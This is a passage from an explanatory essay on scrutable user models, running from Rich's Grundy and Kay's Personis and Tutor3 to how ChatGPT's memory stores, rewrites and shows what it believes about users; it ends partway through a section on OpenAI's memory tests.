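# Scrutable user models and the memory of AI assistants: can people see and correct what a system believes about them?

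## What is a user model, and what makes one scrutable?

A user model is the set of beliefs that a computer system holds about one person and uses to adapt its behaviour to that person. Researchers in the field use "belief" to mean a stored assumption that the program acts on, without implying that the program has a mind. Tutoring programs, online shops and news services have kept user models for decades, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT now keep them too. A user model is scrutable if a person who makes the effort can find out what the system believes about them, why it believes it and how it uses the belief, and can change the belief.

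Suppose a woman tells a chat assistant in the spring that she has stopped eating meat. By winter she eats it again but does not think to tell the assistant. When she asks where to have dinner, it lists only vegetarian restaurants. This selection is an adaptation, meaning something the system produced for her that it would not have produced for a stranger. It is based on a stored line, "the user is vegetarian", which is part of her user model. Her message from the spring is the evidence for that line. In this field, evidence is any recorded observation, statement or rule output that supports or opposes a belief. Because the line repeats something she said, it is a stated memory.

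The same line could have got there another way. Perhaps she never mentioned meat, and only asked for lentil recipes for several weeks because a vegetarian friend was staying with her. Then "the user is vegetarian" is an inference, a conclusion about her that she did not state. A collection of such inferences makes up an inferred profile. The two lines would look identical on a settings page, even though the stated memory was once true and the inference never was. She would need to see the belief's provenance, the record of where it came from, to know whether to update a fact or object to a piece of reasoning.

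She also has a mental model, which is her own understanding of what the system stores, how it works and what it will do. If she thinks the assistant starts afresh with every conversation, she will take its vegetarian suggestions to mean that the neighbourhood has a lot of vegetarian restaurants. She will not look for a wrong entry, because she does not think the assistant keeps any entries about her.

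Assistant memory is the information about a user that a chat assistant keeps between conversations and gives to the language model in later ones. It can contain stated memories and inferences. Either kind is called a system-initiated memory if the assistant saved it without being asked. Users may get a page of individual entries or a memory summary, which is a readable overview that may leave out material the assistant can use.

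All of this is a user model by the older definitions. In *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, Kass and Finin (1989) defined a user model as a source of knowledge containing "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user that may be relevant" to how the system behaves, a definition they adapted from the dialogue researchers Wahlster and Kobsa. They were most interested in models kept in a separate module rather than scattered through the program. Scrutability depends on this separation, since nobody can inspect an assumption that exists only as a side effect of how someone wrote the code.

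On their account, a user model usually contains a person's goals, plans, preferences and knowledge. In one of their examples, a student asks a course adviser whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. Smith isn't, but Professor Jones is. The adviser should mention Jones if the student wants the course, or say what Smith is teaching if the student wants Smith. The adviser can't tell from the question alone which reply would be useful, so the adviser has to know something about the student.

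### Grundy, the librarian

The *Preface* to a 1988 collection on user modelling gives two possible starting dates for the field: 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began publishing on programs that work out the intentions behind what a speaker says, and 1979, when Elaine Rich described a program named Grundy. Before then, designers had mostly built for a typical user. Rich thought this was often not good enough, an objection she later expressed in the title *Users are individuals* (1983).

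*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels. Rich wanted it to size up a stranger quickly, as a librarian can. Long questionnaires were tedious, and Rich also distrusted the answers, citing psychological experiments in which people gave poor accounts of their own thinking and described themselves differently depending on who they were with. So users gave Grundy their name and a few words describing themselves, and it filled in the rest from stereotypes.

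A stereotype here is a bundle of characteristics that tend to go together. Each one sets values for "facets" of a reader, many of them on a scale from −5 to +5, and attaches to each value a confidence rating between 0 and 1000. The stereotype for a sports person, for instance, sets the taste for thrills at 5 (rating 700) and the taste for romance at −5 (rating 500). Certain events, which Rich called triggers, switch a stereotype on. Typing the name "John" switched on the stereotype for men. Where several active stereotypes predicted a value for the same numerical facet, Grundy stored an average weighted by rating:

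$$v = \frac{\sum_i r_i v_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value that stereotype $i$ predicts and $r_i$ is the rating of that prediction. Disagreement between predictions also lowered the confidence in the result. Rich prints the model of a user who described herself as a feminist and an intellectual. Three stereotypes (woman, feminist, intellectual) contributed to her value for piety, which was −3 with a rating of only 423. Grundy kept a list of justifications for each value. The model also puts her tolerance for violence at −5, and the sole justification is that she is a woman, which Grundy had inferred from her first name.

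A sample conversation shows how Grundy found its errors. A user called John Greene typed several words, including "jewish". Grundy inferred from this that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions, and suggested a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he turned it down, Grundy asked about its reasons for the choice one at a time, starting with those most likely to be wrong. It asked about the character development, the romance and the politics, then found the mistaken assumption with its fourth question, about the relationship of man to God. It changed that assumption and stopped asking, because Rich wanted as few questions as possible.

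In 1979, a program already had beliefs with confidence ratings, reasons for them, and a way to correct them. Nothing in the printed dialogue, however, lets Greene look at the model. He could reject a book and answer the program's questions, but he could not find out that it had rated him as tolerant of violence because he was male. Rich stored the justifications so that the program could resolve conflicts among its inferences, and did not design it to show them to the reader.

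Twenty-three people used Grundy, and they called 102 of its 141 book suggestions good (72%), compared with 54 of 114 (47%) when it picked books at random. The comparison slightly favours the user model because Grundy also used the model to choose which features of a book to describe, whereas it chose those at random in the random condition. Some of the gap may therefore come from more appealing descriptions. Rich also reported that Grundy credited ten users with an interest in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them had it. The tenth fitted three separate stereotypes that predicted the interest but was definitely not interested.

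### Models that nobody could see

Later systems made user models last longer. Finin and Drager's *GUMS 1* described a general-purpose service that could maintain long-term models of individuals for any application that needed them. A wrong belief in Grundy could at worst lead it to recommend the wrong novel. When a model outlives the program that built it and is shared by several others, a wrong belief reaches every program that uses the model.

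The worry about invisible models arose mainly in education. An intelligent tutoring system keeps a model of what a student knows and uses it to pick the next exercise. In *Learner Control* (2001), Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, wrote that designers had patterned the early systems on human tutors and that, like human tutors, they were complex, sophisticated and "very likely, inscrutable". She thought this conflicted with telling students to take responsibility for their own learning. She also reported two complaints about adaptive systems in general. One was that they infer too much from too little, which fairly describes what Grundy did with first names. The other, called "hunting", was that the user tries to work out how the system behaves while the system is adjusting to the user, so each is responding to something that keeps changing.

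An open learner model is a teaching system's model of a student's knowledge that the student can see and sometimes challenge. *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models* contrasts it with a closed model, which the student cannot see directly, and suggests that openness makes errors easier to detect. It traces part of the idea to expert systems, rule-based programs that gave advice, to which developers had begun adding features that explained a conclusion.

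Kay's group in Sydney developed the idea further and applied it outside education. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagines a reader called Jane who wonders why her personalised electronic newspaper includes children's films about a dolphin in its selection. A good answer would give the value stored for that interest and explain what produced it. Perhaps she had rated several such films highly, or had ordered some from an online shop that passes its records to the newspaper. Such a detailed answer requires a model that keeps its evidence, and the group had developed one under the name accretion.

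### What "scrutable" means

*Learner Control* describes a scrutable learner model as one that lets its owner see both the model and the processes that led to its conclusions. The documentation for Personis, a framework for building scrutable user models, uses a dictionary definition of scrutable, "understandable upon close examination", and lists questions that a user should be able to ask. Why did the system adapt that way? What music does the system think I like, and why? Where did the system think I was on 1 May 2001? A system can't answer the last question if it overwrites old values.

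If the assistant were scrutable, the woman with the restaurant list could find the line about vegetarianism, trace it to her message in the spring, learn that it filters restaurant searches (and perhaps recipes), and correct it so that Friday's list changes. If any of these steps fails, the model is at best partly scrutable.

Researchers often use terms such as transparency, scrutability and explainability interchangeably, as Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) noted in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, which drew on 222 papers. Four distinctions are worth keeping.

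Transparency means that the system shows something. A banner reading "personalised for you" shows only that the system adapts to the user. Some tutoring systems display a "skillometer", a set of gauges for the student's progress on each skill. Kay called this a good first step, but a student can't see from a gauge which answers moved it.

An explanation such as "Suggested because you are vegetarian" might be the most useful sentence the woman could read, but it doesn't tell her where the system got that belief or give her a way to change it. Explanations can also be plausible and false. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, a University of Sydney paper about a teaching system called Tutor3, argues that an electronic teacher should account for its actions "in terms of the real drivers for adaptation", which rules out a plausible reason made up afterwards.

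Control, in the thin sense, means that a setting exists. She could switch memory off and get a mixed list on Friday, but she wouldn't learn what had gone wrong, and she would lose every correct belief along with the bad one. Scrutability includes a more specific kind of control, which lets her correct the bad belief and keep the rest.

Privacy restricts the flow of information, and a system can protect it without being scrutable. A company could encrypt the line about vegetarianism and keep it from every advertiser, but never show it to the woman herself. The law has long combined the two, though. Kay pointed to the 1995 European data protection directive, which required that people could get their data in intelligible form together with "any available information as to their source". In user modelling, this information about sources is called provenance.

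These terms are often used more loosely than their definitions suggest. In Eiband and colleagues' scheme, questions about transparency can extend to data sources and reasoning steps. The clearest difference in the scheme is that transparency and explainability involve the system informing the user, while scrutability requires users to look for themselves. The scheme describes this as "real effort", a phrase borrowed from Kay and her Sydney colleague Bob Kummerfeld.

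Scrutability therefore requires access on demand, not constant supervision of the user model. Kay expected people to spend very little time scrutinising, perhaps at the end of a piece of work, and to go for very long periods without exercising control at all, but "when they choose to take control, this should be possible." This is sensible, but if designers predicted rare use, low traffic to a memory page is no evidence against the page. The fair test is whether people succeed when they do look.

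### Kay's case for it

*Learner Control* gives six quite different reasons for opening up the user model. The first is that people have a right to access and control personal information about themselves. This reason would hold even if nobody ever found an error in the model.

The second is that the person can judge whether the model is correct. Rich's doubts about self-knowledge apply here, and Kay conceded many of them. Users can enter inaccurate information, and students may rate themselves too high or too low. Kay's remedy was to distinguish what the user volunteered from what the system observed, for example while the student was solving problems. That works well for algebra, where students can be tested, but it's less clear what observation should override a person's own statement about whether she eats meat.

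Third, Kay says that programmers will be more accountable for what they build if they know that users can read the model. Kay gives this one sentence and no evidence, but it is plausible, because programmers would find it harder to leave a line like "tolerates violence, because male" in a product if customers could see it.

Kay marked reflection as the important reason, because students who see a model of their own knowledge may plan and learn better. This is an empirical claim, and it applies mainly to teaching, where self-knowledge is a large part of the purpose. Reflection matters much less for a restaurant recommender. The two remaining reasons are that complex systems ought to be comprehensible, and that seeing what the system is trying to do may ease the hunting problem.

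In the newspaper article from the same year, Kay names a different reason as the strongest, that users "should be able to feel in control". The wording is a little unfortunate, since a page full of switches can make users feel in control without giving them much control.

Kay acknowledged that more choice puts more load on learners and may distract them from learning, and cited the size of Microsoft Word's preference files as a warning from existing software. Kay also acknowledged that scrutability is bloat for people who never use it and extra work for developers, whose employers tend to prefer bright, animated displays.

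Kay still argued that user models should be scrutable, as in the 2006 address *Scrutable Adaptation: Because We Can and Must*. A 2021 keynote, *The Case for Scrutable, Personal, Long-Term User Models for Information Retrieval*, extended the argument from classrooms to search. The idea of a long-term model goes back at least to *Learner Control*, which envisaged learner models spanning decades. In a 2008 talk, *Lost Fragments of the Diamond Age*, Kay contrasted that vision with the Primer, a book that teaches a girl in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. One slide describes the Primer as omniscient, inscrutable and in control. Kay's alternative was a lifelong model in which the learner controls what the system knows, and parents, teachers and peers also play a part.

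## How did scrutable systems let people inspect and change their models?

Grundy stored its conclusions about a reader along with the reasons for them. Software from Kay's group in Sydney instead stored the reasons and worked out a conclusion only when an application requested one. Most of what these systems could show their users follows from that design. Storing evidence as it arrives is called accretion, as in the title of Kay's *Accretion Representation for Scrutable Student Modeling* (2000), and working out a value from it is called resolution.

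### From evidence to a value

The *Introduction* page of the Personis framework's documentation describes a model as a tree whose branches are contexts, such as "Personal", and whose leaves are components. Each component stands for one thing the system may have a belief about, such as the user's weight, a taste in music, or the goal of doing ten chin-ups. It holds a list of evidence rather than a fixed value.

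When an application learns something about the user, it sends the information to the model through an operation that Personis calls "tell". Personis adds a time stamp, the name under which the application registered and the type of evidence, then appends the item to the component's list. Personis allows the new item to contradict older ones.

When an application later requests the component's value, a filter selects the evidence that the application is allowed to access. A procedure called a resolver then computes the value from that evidence and returns it to the application. The application can choose a resolver from a permitted set or accept the default, which in Personis' *Application Program Interface* uses the most recent piece of evidence. A more sophisticated resolver might use Bayesian statistics or an ontology, a structured vocabulary of how concepts relate (so that a liking for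 bebop could count towards a liking for jazz).

In symbols, let $E_c$ be the evidence list of component $c$, let $a$ be the application that asks, let $R$ be the resolver and let $t_e$ be the time stamp of item $e$. The value at time $T$ is

$$v = R\big(\{\,e \in E_c : a \text{ may see } e \text{ and } t_e \le T\,\}\big)$$

For an ordinary request, $T$ is the current time. Setting $T$ to an earlier date gives a historic query, because the resolver then ignores everything that arrived later. However, the result matches what an application believed on that date only if the application had the same resolver and permissions then, and evidence items don't record either.

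Other designers of the period put more effort into keeping their models consistent. *Generic User Modeling Systems* (Kobsa, 2001), a review of twenty years of this software, describes how GUMS checked each new fact against its current assumptions and reported any conflict to the application. Another system, UMT, ran all its inference rules and stereotypes, looked for contradictions among the resulting assumptions, and used various strategies to remove them. Personis gives the opposite advice: "Embrace inconsistency, multiple interpretations!" One practical reason is that programs may need different levels of detail. A program that directs visitors may need Alice's exact location, room 123, while a program that screens calls needs only the fact that she is at work. The same sensor readings can serve both, but not if the model has reduced them to "at work" and discarded the originals.

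The stored evidence also lets an interface answer "why do you believe this?" by listing the items that the resolver used and describing the rule it applied. In the newspaper article, Kay wrote that accretion lets a system explain a belief through its sources and how it interprets them. A person who sees five sources but not the rule can't tell which of them determined the belief.

The system adds a correction to the list like any other item, with the user as its source, and keeps the older items. Overwriting the old value would take less space, but nobody could recover it if the correction turned out to be wrong. More importantly, the new value would look like any other. An appended correction is labelled as coming from the user, so a resolver can rank it above guesses that arrive later.

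### One component, two resolvers

This invented example varies the case of the woman who got a list of vegetarian restaurants. Her model has a component for whether she is vegetarian, and by 9 March that component contains four pieces of evidence.

| Date | Type | Source | What happened | Vegetarian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Stereotype | Sign-up form | She listed yoga as a hobby | Yes |
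| 20 January | Statement by the user | Restaurant app | She answered "no" when the app asked if she was vegetarian | No |
| 2 March | Observation | Recipe app | She saved three lentil recipes | Yes |
| 9 March | Observation | Recipe app | She searched for dishes without meat | Yes |

On 10 March the restaurant app requests the value. If its resolver uses the user's latest statement, and other evidence only when she has never made one, the answer is no. If it uses the Personis default, which takes the latest item of any type, the answer is yes and she gets the vegetarian list.

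Which resolver works better depends on the situation. Trusting her statements works well here because she was cooking for a vegetarian friend. But suppose she gives up meat in the spring, says so, and goes back to it by winter without telling the system. The first resolver would keep treating her as a vegetarian until she said otherwise, while the second would change its answer at the first evidence that she was eating meat.

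She asks why the app thinks she is vegetarian. The interface shows her the search of 9 March and the rule that the latest item takes precedence. She remembers the friend and corrects the belief. This adds a fifth item, a user statement dated 10 March with the value "no". Both resolvers now return "no".

The friend is still there the next day, so she searches for another dish without meat. The resolver that gives priority to statements still returns no. The one that takes the latest item returns yes again, so her correction has lasted only a day. A resolver that counted items would have been worse, because yes would have led three to one before the correction and three to two after it, and the answer would not have changed. A settings page could truthfully display "correction saved" under any of these rules, even when the correction had no effect on the answer.

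The design guarantees that an appended correction survives as evidence, but the correction works only if someone chooses a resolver that gives it enough weight. A list of stored facts, however complete, does not show that choice.

If she had set the filter to block the restaurant app's access to evidence from the recipe app, both resolvers would have returned "no" on 10 March without any correction.

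### um and Personis

The group's first toolkit was um. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes it as a set of tools for building "cooperative" agents. It was cooperative partly because it could help people understand their own user models. It stored attributes with values, along with evidence for and against each one. Kobsa lists the five types of evidence it distinguished: observation, stereotype activation, rule invocation, user input, and things told to the user. As an example of the last type, if a coaching program has just explained a command to someone, that is some reason to think she knows it, though a weaker reason than watching her use it.

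Kay describes two substantial uses of um: a group of coaches that taught people more about their text editor, and an adviser that filtered a database of films. Kay reports experimental results suggesting an association between the user model and learning more about the editor. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that looking at the model caused the learning, because keen learners could have been more inclined to use everything on offer, including the model.

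The coaching work also produced tools for viewing models. Cook, a student in Kay's department, wrote an honours thesis in 1991 on viewable user models for a text editor, and Cook and Kay wrote a report on viewing tools two years later. In 1994 they described a "justified user model", which people could view together with an explanation of its contents. Kay's stated purpose for the viewing tools was to help users make sure that their models were correct.

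Kobsa classed um as a library of functions rather than an independent component, so an application built with it did its own user modelling. Personis, which Kay, Kummerfeld and Lauder (2002) presented as "a server for user models", moved the model out of the application. The model belongs to the person, several applications can contribute to it, and the person decides which of them get access and what each may see.

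Personis offers programmers two calls that are particularly helpful for scrutiny. One lists everything inside a given context, so a viewing program can start at the root of the tree and work through the entire model. The other exports any part of the tree as a text file with all its evidence attached. A viewer built on these calls has no technical reason to omit anything in the model, but it can't show data that applications never put there. For example, an online shop could use Personis and still keep a private log.

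Personis also lets programmers attach rules to a component. Whenever new evidence arrives there, the rule checks the resolved value, and if the value matches a pattern, the rule can add evidence to another component or contact a website. This is convenient, but it complicates corrections. Suppose a rule on the vegetarian component adds "interested in meat substitutes" to the woman's shopping preferences whenever the value is yes. Her correction makes the rule run again, but the value is now no, so the rule does nothing. The line about meat substitutes stays in her shopping preferences unless the programmer also wrote a rule for the opposite case. If rule invocations are recorded as a type of evidence, as they were in um, she can at least trace the line to a rule and correct it separately.

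A more basic objection to accretion is that it never removes anything. Someone who wants a system to stop believing that she is pregnant can add a correction. But if she wants the system to keep no record of the subject, a correction makes things slightly worse by adding another entry about pregnancy. Personis has calls that delete a component or a whole context, but these delete her correction along with everything else. If an application later creates the component again, nothing in the model will show that she objected.

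Like the Sydney group's systems, Doppelgänger, a server built by Jon Orwant, let users inspect and edit their models. But Kobsa found that the academic toolkits of the early 1990s had hardly spread even among researchers. The commercial servers that followed often chose what to show a customer directly from what she did, without recording an explicit belief about her. If a shop recommends a novel because customers with similar purchases bought it, the shop can show a customer her own purchases, but it has no entry such as "likes crime fiction" for her to dispute.

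### Following a belief onto the page

Personis has no part in what an application does with a value after receiving it. The reader of Kay's imaginary newspaper might find that her model lists an interest in dolphin films, but still wonder what a different reader would see and whether she is missing anything. The answers depend on the program that selects the articles as well as on the model.

Marek Czarkowski, a doctoral student at Sydney, worked on scrutability in a series of teaching systems. Czarkowski and Kay (2002), in *A Scrutable Adaptive Hypertext*, described an early version in which students could see which parts of their user model had affected a document and could change the model at any time. According to *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, the first version of Tutor showed students the material it had added for them, but only marked where material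 had been left out. Some students also did not realise they could change their answers later. In tests of a second version, users could not scrutinise the adaptation effectively, so the designers completely rebuilt the explanations for Tutor3.

Tutor3 adapts a lesson by including or omitting fragments of text. The author writes the lesson in ATML, a language that adds simple mark-up to ordinary web pages. A fragment may be a single word or a whole paragraph, and its mark-up specifies which attribute and value a student must have to see it. The student supplies these values by answering questions, and her answers make up the entire user model. An introductory course on the Unix operating system had eight questions, such as whether she wanted to learn the material or revise it, how many examples she liked and whether the history of the subject interested her.

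An adapted page has a link at its foot, "How was this page adapted to you?", which opens a list of the questions that affected the page, with the student's current answer to each. If a page is the same for everyone, a note there states this so that she doesn't look for an explanation. A "show me" link beside each answer opens a second window containing the lesson with its adaptations in colour. Text included because of her answer has a green background, and text left out has a red one. On a page for someone revising the course, for example, the word "revised" is green and "learnt", which a first-time student would see instead, is red. Moving the pointer over an icon beside a coloured fragment displays the condition for including it.

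The red text is clever because it shows a student what the system left out, which a list of its beliefs about her can't do. If the system models her as uninterested in history, she can still see the paragraph on Unix's origins that it omitted and judge whether the omission matters. She can also predict how the page would look if she changed an answer, without changing it. Each explanation opens in its own window, so she can compare several versions.

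The explanation is also faithful because the pop-up gives the exact condition that a human author wrote for each fragment. The software does not need a separate step to infer why it did something.

Tutor3 does all this with an extremely simple model. Every belief comes from the student ticking a box. There are no observations, stereotypes or conflicting evidence, so the system needs no resolver. The designers kept the model simple deliberately, because they thought it unwise to move on to complicated models before they could show that people were able to scrutinise a simple one. Even this one proved difficult, as three of five testers needed help to find the link. Czarkowski and Kay (2006) called a later paper about the system *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity*, and conceded in the rest of the title that learners might not be ready for such control.

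SASY generalised the approach into a framework that authors could use for subjects other than teaching. In a 2006 thesis also titled *A scrutable adaptive hypertext*, Czarkowski presents it with graphical tools for inspecting and controlling the personalisation, and calls the work the first to go beyond scrutable user models and make the adaptation itself scrutable. Czarkowski also points out that people who scrutinise as rarely as Kay expected will have had no training, or will have forgotten it, by the time the system gets something wrong. Better graphics alone won't solve this, so the tools have to be easy to find and make sense to someone using them as if for the first time.

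### Models too large to read

Unlike eight answers, a model that several applications have been adding to for years does not fit on a screen, and Kay expected learner models to become large and to cover many contexts. Developers of complex models commonly had tools for examining them during development. Kay wanted to give comparable access to the people the models described, who know much less about how the software works and have other things to do.

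Kay proposed an overview that gives a person a rough idea of the whole model, with separate tools for examining the details. The tree in Personis suits this quite well, because a viewer can show the contexts first, open one to display its components, and open a component to display its evidence. Graphical versions may draw broad categories as circles that split into more specific ones when the user clicks them. The Sydney group's own viewer for large models was VlUM, introduced in *VlUM, a Web-Based Visualisation of Large User Models* (Uther and Kay, 2003).

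The group combined VlUM with a program that built ontologies from online dictionaries. A person could then see recorded interests alongside others the software had inferred from them, and could vary how far the inference went. In a small study, people managed to explore models this way, but the models described two hypothetical users, so the study could not test whether people would notice a mistake about themselves.

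The group's design shows how an overview can mislead users about what an application will do. To show "vegetarian: no", the viewer needs a resolver to interpret the evidence. If the viewer uses the user's latest statement while the restaurant app uses the latest item of any kind, the woman can open her model on 10 March, see that it correctly lists her as eating meat, and still get vegetarian restaurants. A viewer should therefore show the value that a particular application would get, or at least make it clear when applications get different ones.

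People may also not know the words a model uses. Kay imagines a student who finds an entry in her mathematics learner model named "minuend", the number from which another is subtracted. If she doesn't know the word, she can't understand the belief, let alone correct it. Renaming the entry "subtraction" would help her read it, but a tutoring program may separate the two because students make different mistakes with each. Kay points out that learner models often need to represent things for which a typical learner has no word. An expert would have less trouble, but even the newspaper reader would need to know that Carr-Boyd is a contemporary Australian composer before she could say whether the system is right about her taste for that music. The viewer has to explain the model's terms as well as its beliefs, which is why Kay listed support for vocabulary alongside the overview and the detailed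 view.

Kay suggests that a learner could also experiment by changing her model to describe someone far more knowledgeable, seeing how the teaching changes, and then undoing the change. This needs care in a system that keeps all its evidence, because the pretend statement that she is an expert would be stored alongside her real ones, and a resolver that uses the latest statement would treat her as an expert. One solution would be to experiment on a copy. Personis can export part of a model and import it into a different context, and a programmer could use this to let her try changes without altering the original.

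*Creating personalized systems that people can scrutinize and control* (Kay and Kummerfeld, 2012) covered the subject in 42 pages, about two decades after Cook's thesis on viewable models. By then, um and Personis had for years been able to hold conflicting evidence from many sources, and Tutor3 had been able to show precisely how a belief changed a page. Doing both in one system is hard when the model is large and full of inferences and the application combines many of them in a single result. A restaurant list that depends on forty components, each with its own evidence and perhaps its own resolver, is much harder to explain than a green paragraph with one condition.

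### Five things to check

The Sydney systems suggest five questions to ask about any software that keeps a user model.

1. Contents: can the person see everything in the model that the software may act on? A Personis viewer can work through the whole tree. An overview alone isn't enough if some beliefs never appear in it.
2. Provenance: can the person find out where a belief came from, when it arrived, and whether they stated it or the software inferred it? In um, the source, type and time stamp of each piece of evidence supplied this.
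3. Use: can the person see which beliefs affected a particular result, and what they would have got otherwise? Tutor3 did this with its green and red text.
4. Correction: can the person change one wrong belief and keep the rest, with a record that the change came from them?
5. Effect of correction: does the next result change, and does it stay changed when new evidence arrives? The woman's correction on 10 March passed the first half of this test under the Personis default and failed the second half a day later.

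## What do chat assistants store, and what do they let people see?

Chat assistants mostly store what they learn about a person as sentences, while Personis stores it as dated, labelled items of evidence. The language model that writes an assistant's replies keeps nothing between conversations. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only the text that the surrounding software gives it for the current reply, including any memories of the user. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists a setting, separate from memory, for training future models on people's chats.

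### From a remark to a reply

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle memory differently, but the process can have up to five steps. The software selects information, stores it, rewrites it, retrieves it and places it in the text that the model reads. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT in May which suitcase to buy and mentions in passing, "I'm going to Singapore in July."

The software first has to pick out the remark as worth keeping. In ChatGPT's original design, the language model did this during the conversation. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print the instructions it received at the start of every conversation, and they described a tool called "bio". To save something, the model wrote a message to this tool, so the note was in the model's words, perhaps "User is travelling to Singapore in July". In later designs, a background process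 can also pick out the remark afterwards by reading many old conversations.

The stored version may be a line in a list, a short file on one topic or part of a longer summary. Some systems also keep the original chat and search it when needed. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the announcement Willison discussed, told users that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". The man could read the note about Singapore but couldn't trace it back to his question about the suitcase.

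Then the software may rewrite what it has stored, for example by merging two facts if the man mentions in June that the trip is for work. It can also revise an entry because time has passed. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, gives nearly the same example, in which "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This is useful because ChatGPT might otherwise still recommend restaurants in Singapore in August. But the man only said that he was going. If he cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the revised entry is a false inference, even though the original was a fair record of what he said.

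When he asks in late June what to pack, the software has to retrieve the entry. If the list of notes is short, the software can add it to every conversation, as ChatGPT did in 2024. Years of chats are too long to add in full, so the software has to search them. Anthropic's Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks for passages related to the request and adds them to the model's input. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to help.

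Finally, the software adds the retrieved text to the model's input along with the question. The model can now suggest light clothes and an umbrella without mentioning Singapore. Memory can also affect a reply before the model starts writing it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, for example by using dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. For the woman with the outdated vegetarian entry, the search would be narrower, and the results given to the model might not include any restaurants that serve meat.

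If the man gets a packing list for cold weather, he can't tell which step failed. The software may never have saved the remark, may have dropped it in a rewrite, or may have failed to find it. The model may also have received the note and ignored it. A memory page can help with the first two because it shows at least part of what the software has stored. To check the other two, he would need to know what text the model received for that reply.

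### The saved list

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024, launched it more widely in April, and extended it to free accounts in September. Users could ask ChatGPT to save something or "let it pick up details itself". In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

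Accounts of this design from 2026 tend to leave out the second route. OpenAI now says that the old system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction beginning with "remember". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* goes further and says the system saved only what users explicitly asked it to. The 2024 announcement contradicts this. From the start, ChatGPT could save memories without being asked, although it probably missed a lot of what people mentioned in passing.

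Users could easily open the saved list in the settings, read the entries and delete one or all of them. In September 2024, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice to the chat that appeared when ChatGPT saved something. The notice led to the list, so users could check the entry while they still remembered what they had written. OpenAI also said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked.

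Deleting a chat did not delete the memories ChatGPT had made from it, so users had to remember to delete both. OpenAI says the memories also often became wrong or irrelevant over time, and compares using the system to talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else.

### Chat history without a list

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI gave paying users a second form of memory that let ChatGPT refer to all their past conversations. Free users got a lighter version in June. OpenAI described the new material as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". It now calls the underlying process the first version of "dreaming", its name for going through a person's chat history in the background to curate memories.

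The two forms of memory had separate settings. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* illustrates chat history with a user who once said they liked Thai food. When the user later asks what to have for lunch, ChatGPT may take that remark into account. OpenAI warns that details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is helpful to remember, and advises people to use a saved memory for anything they always want ChatGPT to keep.

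This made ChatGPT's user model larger and harder to inspect. The settings page had a button for managing saved memories but only a switch for chat history. OpenAI said people could ask ChatGPT what it had gathered about them. The answer might be helpful, but a language model generates it and may leave things out, and the user has no list to check it against.

Some users wanted to choose which conversations ChatGPT could draw on. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT release notes*, had asked for control "on as fine-grained a level as possible without it being frustrating to use". He welcomed project-only memory, an option OpenAI introduced in August 2025. A project is a group of chats, and this option limits ChatGPT to context from chats within the project and keeps that context from being used outside it. At first, users could choose the option only when creating a project. According to OpenAI's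 *ChatGPT release notes*, since 14 August 2026 they can also change it later, unless the project is shared. The option works much like the access filters in Personis, except that the user filters whole groups of conversations rather than types of evidence.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "memory sources" on all consumer plans to show which memories had contributed to a reply. Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces the release note. By then, ChatGPT could also draw on files and, for some users, a connected Gmail account, so a page listing saved memories would no longer have covered most of what the model could receive about a person.

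### Dreaming and the memory summary

The current system launched on 4 June 2026, first for paying users in the United States. OpenAI says the 2025 version of dreaming was never good enough to work alone, so ChatGPT used it alongside the saved list. The new version can replace the list. It also needs only about a fifth as much computing power to serve free users, so OpenAI could plan to offer it to them within weeks.

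The most visible change for users is the memory summary, a profile that ChatGPT now shows in ordinary prose. The Decoder describes it as divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The summary is easier to read than a hundred separate notes, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details, for instance because they are less relevant or come from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So the man may see in the summary that ChatGPT believes he went to Singapore, but if the summary doesn't mention Singapore, ChatGPT may still believe it.

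A demonstration from OpenAI shows why someone might want more than a summary. A user with a work trip to Singapore in July asks for help planning a few free days. OpenAI says ChatGPT already knows three things about this user from earlier travel planning: they enjoy wildlife photography, prefer hotels with strong air conditioning, and like quiet dinners more than crowded bars. The reply suggests a bird park and a night safari, which fit the interest in wildlife. But for the first evening it favours restaurants with reservations over the city's open-air food centres "because you dislike cramped solo seating", which isn't one of the three preferences. The user may have said this in another chat, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from the preference for quiet dinners, but the reply presents it as fact either way.

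ChatGPT can also collect information about people from outside their chats. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, a Mac feature that lets ChatGPT refer to a record of the user's activity in apps and on websites. It is off by default, and users can inspect and delete items on its timeline. Unlike the memory summary, the timeline shows recorded events before ChatGPT condenses them into prose.

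### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI compared the three generations of ChatGPT's memory on recall, preferences and freshness. In a recall test, a user who has previously discussed their camera asks what they need to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater, and the reply should recommend something compatible with that camera. In a preference test, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. Freshness tests check whether the reply is still right after time has passed. For example, someone who is back from Singapore and wants a takeaway should get suggestions near home.

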